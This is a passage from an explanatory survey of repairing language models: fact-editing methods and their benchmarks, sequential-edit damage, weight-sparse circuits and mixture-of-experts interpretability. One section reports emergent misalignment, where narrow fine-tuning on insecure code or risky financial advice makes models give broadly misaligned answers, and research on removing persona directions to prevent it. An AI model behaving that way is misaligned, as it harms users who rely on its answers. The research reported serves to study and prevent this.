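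Finally, the model should keep its general abilities, including the ability to write. One rival method produced text that kept repeating the word "medicine". ROME avoided this, but 15 volunteers found its text somewhat less fluent than a fine-tuned model's. The automatic fluency score did not show this difference.

CounterFact, a benchmark that Meng and colleagues built, applies these tests on a large scale, except for implied facts. It has 21,919 false facts, each with about two paraphrases, ten prompts about nearby subjects and three openings for longer text. Its main scores are percentages of prompts on which the model gives the desired answer a higher probability than the alternative:

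| Edits and model | Version | New fact | Paraphrases | Nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edit, GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| 10,000 edits, GPT-J | Unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| | ROME, one by one | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| | MEMIT, all at once | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B | Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
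| | MEMIT, batches of 100 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit, batches of 100 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

Because each prompt compares two answers, guessing would score 50%. After 10,000 edits with ROME, GPT-J was guessing on all three tests.

A single ROME edit lowers the score on nearby facts by less than three points, which is evidence that repairs need not disturb everything. AlphaEdit did far better than MEMIT in the same conditions, but its score on nearby facts still fell by 22 points, even though it was designed to leave old knowledge untouched. The nearby facts may not have been among the 100,000 in the sample, and their keys probably overlap with those of the edited facts. AlphaEdit also edits several layers, so a change in one can alter the keys that reach the next.

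These changes are quick to compute. MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make 10,000 edits, or about 2.7 seconds each. Testing whether the same edits altered nearby facts takes about 100,000 prompts, and the test covers only the facts that somebody thought to include.

### Overwriting a fact where it isn't stored

The success of ROME seemed to confirm that causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J could reproduce. They traced each fact, edited it with ROME at several layers, and compared the tracing effect at each layer with the success of the edit there. If tracing finds where a fact is stored and that is the best place to edit it, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects.

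At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but edits in the normal layers worked for those facts too.

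Tracing had little variation to explain, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. However, the result also held for paraphrases, nearby facts, another model, another dataset and other editing methods. Hase and colleagues then varied the task, for example by erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation, and it helped most when the editing task copied the tracing procedure by making the model produce the right answer from a noisy subject.

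They explain that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A similar edit is possible in the postage program. Its converter failed to turn pounds into kilograms, but an engineer could correct the bill by having the printer multiply the price by 0.45 whenever the order is in pounds. Anything else that read the converter's output would still get the wrong weight. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the fault was.

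This reduces search effort in one way, because an engineer who only wants to change the model's answer doesn't need to trace each fact. Current practice is consistent with this. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed layers 4 to 8 for every fact they edited in two eight-billion-parameter models. But an engineer who wants to remove a fact, or correct it everywhere the model uses it, may still need to find its other copies.

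### Facts that should change too

A repair can fail by changing too little. If a model learns that Prince has another sibling, several other answers should change as well. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark of 5,000 edits to test this. They avoided the uncertainty of the Curie example by asking only about facts that logic or a knowledge base could settle. One of their examples gives Prince a fictitious brother, Nicholas Carminowe:

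| Test | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings | Yes, to include Prince |
| Composition with the new object | Professions of Prince's siblings | Yes, to include Carminowe's |
| Composition with another subject | Siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Yes, since Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | Siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Yes, since he is Prince |
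| Preservation | Whether Tyka Nelson is Prince's sister | No |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | No |

An edit that changed only the answer to the exact question would pass the last two tests and fail the other four. Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models and found that the edits often failed to change the implied facts. Larger models did better, and edits to well-known subjects caused more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, worked best but still left much room for improvement.

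Later papers disagree about which implied facts are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) singles out questions that need two steps, and notes that performance generally falls further with three or four. *ChainEdit* (2025) considers logical generalisation the hardest. One cause of such failures is that these models store a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues noted that changing the answer to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change the answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so each needs its own edit.

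A database that kept a separate list of siblings for each person would also need two changes, one to Prince's list and one to Carminowe's. Its designer could avoid this by storing each pair of siblings once and computing both lists from those pairs. An engineer editing a language model has no table of pairs to consult, and can't tell in advance which implied answers the model will recompute and which it has stored separately.

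*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that unwanted changes mainly affect facts whose internal representations in the model are similar to that of the edited fact. If so, an engineer could choose tests by measuring which prompts have representations close to that of the edited one. The paper also warns that facts the model represents similarly may not seem related to people, so a hand-written list of related facts could miss the affected ones.

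### Letting the model write its own answer

An edited model doesn't have to write an answer to be scored on CounterFact. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited models to correct their wrong answers. Published tests had suggested that about 96% of edits succeed. When Llama 2 7B had to answer the corrected questions under normal conditions, six editing methods averaged 38.5%, with ROME at 58.5% and MEMIT at 55.2%.

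The questions themselves were only slightly harder to edit than those in older benchmarks. Most of the difference came from the test. Yang and colleagues changed its conditions one at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. In this table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
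| Instructions precede the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Another language model judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| The answer ends where the model stops | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The usual test uses teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier words of the answer at every step. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model is given "Wilhelm Conrad" before predicting the surname, even if it would have begun with a different name. The test also cuts the answer off at the correct answer's length. Without that cutoff, one edited model repeated Röntgen's full name again and again. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends, wrote that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

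An unedited model can also keep writing after a correct answer, so editing may not have caused the entire drop in the last row. Still, a repaired model has to give the right answer in use, and the usual test greatly overestimates how often it does.

### Thousands of edits in a row

Engineers discover faults over time, so they can't always compute their repairs in a single batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT edits to GPT-J one at a time and found that answers about nearby facts deteriorated continuously. The model also forgot earlier edits, though only a little over a third as many as with ROME. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, ROME and MEMIT had success rates of 0.2% or less after 1,000 single edits. The fine-tuning method averaged 40.5% but badly damaged unrelated answers. A method that keeps its edits in an external store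 preserved all the unrelated answers but got only about 2% of the edited ones right.

AlphaEdit lasts longer. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced its main scores at 2,000 edits, again in batches of 100. At 5,000 edits, the success rates of all four models they tested were close to 50%, no better than guessing. By 10,000 edits, the rate was back up to 97.8% for GPT-J and 69.4% for Llama 3 8B. Accumulated damage shouldn't repair itself, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. The damage to general ability is clearer, as Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Its score on a test of refusing unsafe requests and answering harmless ones also fell sharply after about 5,000 edits.

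They also found incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, when the probability scores were still excellent. Fixing a suspected fault in the text-generation code helped the unedited models but not the edited ones. AlphaEdit's success also varied between model designs. It reached 99.8% on Qwen2.5 3B and lowered the score on nearby facts by only four points, but it reached 45% on Gemma 2 2B. A likely reason is that Gemma rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, while AlphaEdit assumes that its change reaches the stream unaltered.

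Liu and colleagues explained in November 2026 why edits made in sequence do more damage than the same edits computed together. In a simple example, a memory has a single weight. Every edit has the same key, 1, and a target answer 1 above the original value. Old knowledge counts as one further key, whose target is the original value. A method that ignores earlier edits adds 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 each time, so after 10,000 edits the weight has moved by 5,000. If the method includes earlier keys in its covariance term, as AlphaEdit does, edit number t adds only 1/(t + 1), and the total is about 8.8. Computing all 10,000 edits in one batch would move the weight by 10,000/10,001, or almost exactly 1.

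This is an extreme case, since real keys differ, but it matches the general upper limits that Liu and colleagues proved. The weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits in the first case and to its logarithm in the second, while their growth in the batch solution has a fixed limit. The remedy is to subtract from each new edit what earlier edits already contributed for its key. The editor then reaches the batch solution after every step, using a saved copy of the original weights but without storing all the old edits.

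A test of 10,000 single edits to Qwen3 8B used a stricter standard, which required the new answer to be the most probable one of all. The second benchmark, ZsRE, consists of ordinary factual questions.

| After | 1,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: edited facts | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| CounterFact: paraphrases | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| CounterFact: unrelated prompts | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| ZsRE: edited facts | 94.8% | 90.9% |
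| ZsRE: paraphrases | 89.1% | 84.5% |
| ZsRE: unrelated prompts | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| MMLU accuracy (after CounterFact edits) | 72.5% | 70.5% |

It is the best result so far for long sequences of single edits to a model's weights. Ten times as many edits lowered the model's general-knowledge score by only two points, while older methods would have ruined the model. But half of the CounterFact edits still failed when the wording changed. The scores on unrelated prompts are hard to interpret without the unedited model's scores. If they measure correct answers, as earlier ZsRE tests did, the model may not have known many of them even before editing. If they measure unchanged answers, over 90% of the answers to CounterFact's unrelated prompts changed, most of them within the first 1,000 edits.

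The mathematical guarantee covers edits to one layer, or to several layers treated independently, and it doesn't ensure that the model can use the new facts. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested how well edited models follow instructions. Its own method's overall score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40. The number of repairs a model seems to tolerate therefore depends heavily on what the engineer tests afterwards.

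### Narrow training with broad effects

The effects of fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of examples, can spread much further than those of a factual edit. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, as described in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In one replication, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers on general questions from 0% to 40.7%.

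An engineer who checked such a model only on finance would miss most of the damage. This is good evidence that every intervention in a dense network is global. ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing* makes a similar case on conceptual grounds, without experiments. Its slogan is "A fact is not stored; it is enacted", and it argues that an edit reshapes a region of the model's activation space and can shift its wider behaviour.

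A change that affects many topics may still be simple inside the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in the residual stream that it associates with a persona, a character the model can take on. The researchers repeated a harmful fine-tuning run while removing these directions from the activations at every step, and broad misalignment fell to 0.0%. Removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%, about the same as removing nothing.

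Random directions usually carry less of a model's activity than directions chosen for their importance, and the researchers didn't run a control that matched the amount of activity. Removing any heavily used directions might therefore have reduced misalignment. The persona directions also overlap with a direction linked to the model's normal behaviour as an assistant, so the intervention might have worked by impairing that behaviour. The researchers ruled this out by removing only the part that doesn't overlap, and misalignment stayed at 0.0%. Another team, Drake and Eberstadt, also reduced misalignment this way in models of two other sizes, with random controls matched for magnitude.

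Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further signs that the damage from harmful fine-tuning has structure. The damage was broad but uneven across questions, and the model's activations before fine-tuning could be used to predict which questions would be affected. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts in partly the same directions.

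Preventing the change during training is easier than reversing it later. After Llama was trained on risky financial advice, one attempted repair was steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Steering towards honesty lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% with one technique and 20.8% with another. On a separate honesty test, the steered model scored 79.4% and 74.6%, compared with 56.3% before any harmful training. So steering left much of the misalignment in place and also changed other behaviour. A direction chosen for the misalignment itself might work better than a general one for honesty.

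Changing a shared weight usually changes many outputs by a tiny amount, so the claim that every intervention is global is literally true but unimportant. It is false if it means that every intervention does noticeable damage, since single factual edits leave most nearby answers intact and 10,000 edits can leave general knowledge almost unharmed. The claim is most useful as a reminder to check unrelated answers after a repair, because the subject of a repair doesn't show how far its effects will reach. For example, training a model on financial advice can alter answers that have nothing to do with money. Measuring how a repair shifts known directions, such as those for a persona, could reveal some of these effects early, but only along directions already identified.

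## Training with few connections so that circuits are small

Dense networks are hard to trace and edit partly because their wiring doesn't show where one part ends and another begins. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published transformers they had trained with nearly all weights at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to follow.

### Keeping only the largest weights

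The models resemble GPT-2, usually with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions (called channels in the paper). The training text is Python code generated by other language models. After every training step, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough.

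Training starts with a dense model. Over the first half of training, the procedure gradually lowers the share of weights it keeps, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. It also limits how many activations can be nonzero, usually to a quarter of them. One part of the model stays dense, a table that scores every possible next token from the current token alone. Without it, the few remaining weights would have to store which tokens often follow each other.

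Keeping fewer nonzero weights makes the model's circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Each neuron then has fewer connections, and there are more possible places for those connections.

### Pruning the model to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one task, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the two need different code.

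For each task, a pruning algorithm looks for the smallest circuit that still does the task. The nodes of a circuit are neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. The edges are the nonzero weights between them. The algorithm gives every node a switch, freezes switched-off nodes at their average activation, and adjusts the switches to minimise

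task loss + *c* × number of nodes kept

where *c* sets the price of a node. The target is a task loss of 0.15, which means that the circuit typically gives the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

On average, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on general text. Removing a circuit from the sparse model badly damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task. The comparison counts whole neurons and channels, which puts dense models at a disadvantage because their functions may be separable only along combinations of these units. However, an engineer can read individual neurons and channels without training a second network.

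The researchers then worked out what three of the circuits do, spending about one researcher-day on each. They had picked these three circuits for their apparent simplicity.

### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. Most of its computation happens in an attention head. The head computes a key and a value for every position in the text, and a query for the position where the model is about to write. It then averages the values, giving the most weight to positions whose keys match the query.

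1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In a later attention layer, a head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the query is always about the same, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its value. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

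The researchers tested whether the query is constant by fixing it at one value on general text. This raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query. Treating the query as constant is therefore a good approximation on general text, but not exact.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to this circuit. Tracing the other 32 could show what else these parts do. In a dense model of the same width, a single neuron would have about 4,100 edges, because it would read from and write to all 2,048 channels.

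### Counting brackets

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. A list that contains another list needs two. One signal marks every opening bracket. An attention head averages this signal over all the text so far, and a second head makes the model write two brackets if the average is above a threshold.

An average is not a count, and Gao and colleagues realised that this should cause errors. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.075:

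| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit writes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two | One |

The real model made both kinds of mistake. The researchers confirmed the long-list error in the full, unpruned model, and dense models of similar ability made it too. This is the best evidence so far that sparse circuits help people find failures, because the description of the circuit led the researchers to errors that nobody had been looking for. The shared error doesn't prove that dense models count brackets the same way, since other mechanisms could also fail on long lists.

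This circuit was much harder to isolate than the one for quotation marks. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers left out another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 edges. They also removed parts by hand that seemed redundant and manually rescaled others to compensate. They doubt that anyone could easily trace this circuit without examples of the task. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

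### A small circuit for a nonsense task

In the LessWrong post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. In two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one, as Gao and colleagues had found. In the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

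Drori then ran the pruning algorithm on a nonsensical task. The correct next word was "is" after a sentence opening with a male name, such as "when leo went to the woods", and "when" after one with a female name. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes. As with the masks that Csordás and colleagues trained, pruning may create a small, accurate circuit that the model did not already contain.

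Some circuits for sensible tasks were also misleading. In the full model, one attention head attends to the earlier name to choose the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every word, and gets the right answer only because the remaining nodes are almost inactive on everything except names. Other nodes responded to different things before and after pruning.

For someone planning a repair, the most worrying result is that pruning can produce a circuit that follows a rule the full model doesn't use. Drori pruned a model using sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". These sentences always paired a man with a woman, so two rules fit them equally well. A circuit could choose the pronoun that matches the first name, or the opposite of the one that matches the second. The rules disagree when both people have the same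 gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it must mostly follow the first rule. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender.

Normalisation causes part of this problem. It rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a layer reads it. Suppose the stream has size 10, and a few nodes contribute 1 towards the right answer. Rescaling the stream to size 1 reduces their contribution to 0.1. If pruning first shrinks the stream to size 2, the same nodes contribute 0.5 after rescaling, so they seem five times as important. When Drori froze the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised more like the full model in one case and less like it in another.

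Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and says that these results are little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. Drori proposes finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. A commenter suggested switching off random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes, as Bushnaq and colleagues do.

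The original circuits may be more faithful than Drori's. Drori set switched-off nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits in these models, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful but would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The bracket circuit also predicted mistakes in the full model, which is evidence for it that doesn't depend on pruning. The sixteenfold difference in size has no such evidence behind it, and a stricter method could make it smaller or larger.

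### Reading one weight at a time

Researchers can also study a sparse model without choosing a task or pruning anything. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked when each weight matters. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large body of text, and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then read the text at those places and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as short Python tests. One of the best tested whether the current token was "import" or "from".

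Each description was tested by removing the weight everywhere except where the description holds, then removing it only where the description holds. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004. If keeping it only where the description holds leaves an increase of 0.00004, this recovers 90% of the effect. If keeping it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.00036, this recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the description covers no more than half of all positions. The strictest count requires a weight to pass reliably on average across ten pieces of text not used to write the description.

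| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | Python | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | General text | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training text. The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12% to 31%. Scores also depend on which language model writes the descriptions, though the ranking of the four scored models did not change.

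The low scores for dense models confirm that single weights are the wrong parts to study in those models. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed. Some of them may have simple roles that the Python tests couldn't express, since the tests mainly used nearby tokens and had no good way to represent, for example, that a phrase refers to a person.

The descriptions also identify only when a weight matters, not what it computes, but they can be more specific than a label for the whole neuron. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The descriptions distinguish weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, so an engineer whose model mishandled only three-digit numbers would know which weight to examine first.

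### The compute penalty

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model trains in one day, a comparable sparse model would take 100 days to almost three years on the same hardware.

Gao and colleagues attribute the penalty mostly to graphics chips, which do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply whole blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. With 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights still contains about 33 nonzero weights on average, so the chip can rarely skip a block. Training also has to compute updates for the weights that are zero, since any of them might become nonzero later. Better software could reduce the penalty, but the researchers argue that even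 specialised hardware couldn't make such models as efficient as dense ones.

A post by a member of the team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls this "a terrible cost" but justifies it because zeroing weights is a very straightforward way to ensure that no interference weights remain. The team also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists both problems as unsolved.

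### Cheaper ways to get sparse parts

Researchers can use a sparse model as a guide to a dense one instead of running the sparse model in practice. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and linked the two at each layer with a bridge, a pair of maps that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Their training objective favors computations that can start in one model, cross a bridge, and finish in the other with nearly the same output as the dense model. This has worked only in early tests with four-layer models, and it still requires training a sparse model.

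Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a finished dense model and approximate a weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit. The column determines which inputs feed into the unit, and the row determines which outputs it affects. A subcomponent in the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues has the same form but usually connects to every input and output. For a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, such a subcomponent has 5,000 connections, while a sparse unit might have a few dozen.

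At equal accuracy, this method usually needed fewer connections per circuit than transcoders or an adapted version of Bushnaq and colleagues' method, and less than 1% as much data. Yan and colleagues applied it to models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, though they replaced only one matrix in that model. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, they needed further training to repair the accumulated errors. Their main test of a circuit sets everything outside it to average values, so it has the weakness that Drori warns about, as do Bushnaq and colleagues.

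Deleting the smaller weights of a trained model would be simpler still, but it doesn't seem to make the circuits smaller. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a vision transformer and then retrained it to recover accuracy. Its wiring became more modular by a measure based on the n-cut, but the circuits for recognising 100 kinds of object took up 15.6% to 15.9% of the nodes, compared with 15.0% in the original. Zhang compared circuits of equal faithfulness and limited the rescaling that Drori found. The circuits may not have shrunk because a network can organise its computation around missing connections only if they are missing while it learns.

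Limiting activity instead of connections takes much less compute. In *Sparse Transformer*, every MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active on each token. Predictions of whether a neuron would be active on new text, based on a description of that neuron, were correct 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight while keeping the same loss required layers only about 2.3 times as wide. However, the model has only five layers, and its weights are still dense, so each neuron connects to every channel.

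### Penalties for long connections and for activity

Training can also favour modular wiring without fixing the number of weights. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced one such method, brain-inspired modular training, in *Seeing is Believing*. It gives every neuron a position in an imaginary space and penalises each weight more the larger it is and the further apart its two neurons are. If the penalty were simply size times distance, a weight of 2 would have a penalty of 6 across three units of distance but only 2 across one. The procedure sometimes swaps two neurons' positions to shorten their connections, which doesn't change what the network computes. Neurons that work together therefore end up close together, where a person can see them as a group. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) point out in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that the method has increased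 modularity with little loss of performance, but only on small tasks.

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, used noise instead. They trained small networks to compute four unrelated functions of four inputs. Adding the same amount of noise to every neuron left the wiring mixed. When the noise grew with a neuron's activity, the network separated into four groups. A penalty without any noise had a similar effect. For a network with one hidden layer, it is proportional to

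Σ *w*² |*h*|^α

where *h* is a neuron's activity, *w* is an outgoing weight, and α sets how fast the noise grows with activity.

Suppose two neurons carry two signals, only one of which is present, at strength 1, and each neuron's squared outgoing weights add up to 1. If each signal has its own neuron, the activities are 1 and 0, and with α = 1 the penalty is 1. If both neurons carry an equal mixture, the activities are both 0.71, and the penalty is 1.41. With α = 0, the penalty doesn't depend on activity and is 2 for both arrangements, so it doesn't discourage mixing. More noise produced clearer groups but less accurate networks, and the number of training examples needed grew exponentially with the number of separate functions.

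### From diagnosis to repair

Gao and colleagues explained why their model fails on long lists, but they didn't report repairing it. In the example with a threshold of 0.075, changing the threshold can't fix the problem, because the long nested list and the short flat list have the same average, 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 would make the model classify the nested list correctly but the flat list incorrectly. The model needs other information, such as the length of the text, and therefore new connections. Reading the circuit would save an engineer from trying to repair the model by changing one weight, but the repair would still be difficult.

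The bridge experiments came closer to changing behaviour. The researchers gave the dense model a double-quoted string and changed one channel in the sparse model as if the string were single-quoted. Translating this change across the bridge made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar intervention on a second task had a weaker effect. Both interventions steered the model without changing its weights, so the old behaviour would return on the next prompt.

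The best evidence about repairs comes from circuits in a dense model. Zhang deleted 70% of a vision transformer's weights without retraining it, which lowered its accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the deleted weights inside the original model's alligator circuit returned accuracy to 92%. Across 100 classes, restoring weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the probability of the right class. Restoring the same number of weights in other circuits or among random nodes undid at most 42%. Restoring some weights chosen by another method made the model mistake images of other things for the class, but restoring those in the class's own circuit did not.

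These dense circuits contain about 11,000 nodes each, far too many for a person to read, but they still showed where a repair was needed. Small circuits may therefore matter more for understanding a failure than for locating it. However, Zhang had caused the damage and kept the original weights, so the repair only had to restore them. That would not work for a fault that comes from training, because there would be no correct weights to restore.

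Sparse wiring should also make checking easier, because an engineer can list what a changed neuron connects to. The change may spread beyond that list, since every part that reads an affected channel may pass it on. Descriptions of single weights could narrow the check further. If removing a weight has an effect almost only after "import" or "from", an engineer can test those places first. With a score of 0.75, up to a quarter of the weight's effect could still fall elsewhere, and the score doesn't measure what happens when the weight is changed to a new value. Measuring the benefit would require repairing the same fault in a sparse and a dense model of equal ability and counting the side effects in both.

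## Using the experts of a mixture-of-experts model as components

Weight-sparse models are too inefficient for everyday use, but a more efficient kind of sparsity is already standard. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) noted that the ten top-ranked language models with published architectures were all mixtures of experts. Developers chose this design to save computation, but it also divides each MLP layer into separate subnetworks, called experts. Anyone running the model can see which experts it used, so an engineer might hope to trace a fault to one expert and repair only that one.

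### How the router chooses

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP with many smaller ones, the experts. A router, usually a single matrix, gives every expert a score for the current token. The layer keeps only the *k* experts with the highest scores (top-*k* selection), turns their scores into weights, and adds up their weighted outputs:

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x),  gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and sᵢ is its score. Both sums cover only the chosen experts. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the layer keeps two, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two experts don't run. Some models compute the weights over all the experts before choosing, so the chosen experts' weights add up to less than 1.

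Without intervention, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing penalty, commonly

αN Σ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of a batch's tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α is a small constant such as 0.01. With four experts and one expert per token, a perfectly even split has a penalty of α, while sending everything to one expert has a penalty of 4α. The formula doesn't consider what the tokens are about.

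Routing makes part of the search for a fault easy. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from Alibaba, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and uses eight per layer for each token, so each token passes through 384 of the 6,144 experts. If the model writes a wrong word, the other 5,760 experts did not run at that position and can't have contributed directly. They may still have affected the word by processing earlier tokens, because the attention layers carry those results forward. How much an engineer gains from narrowing the search to one expert depends on what else that expert does.

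### Are the neurons in experts easier to read?

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, such as whether a token is a verb, a LaTeX superscript or part of a function call. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise it from the activations of one to 64 neurons. Probes did better on experts than on dense layers, especially with a single neuron. With just one neuron, probes on experts often came close to their best score, while probes on dense layers did poorly.

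The advantage doesn't seem to come from size. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters per token, clearly beat the dense OLMo-7B. Models that use a smaller share of their experts also did better. For example, Mixtral, which uses two of its eight experts per token, scored below Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a smaller share.

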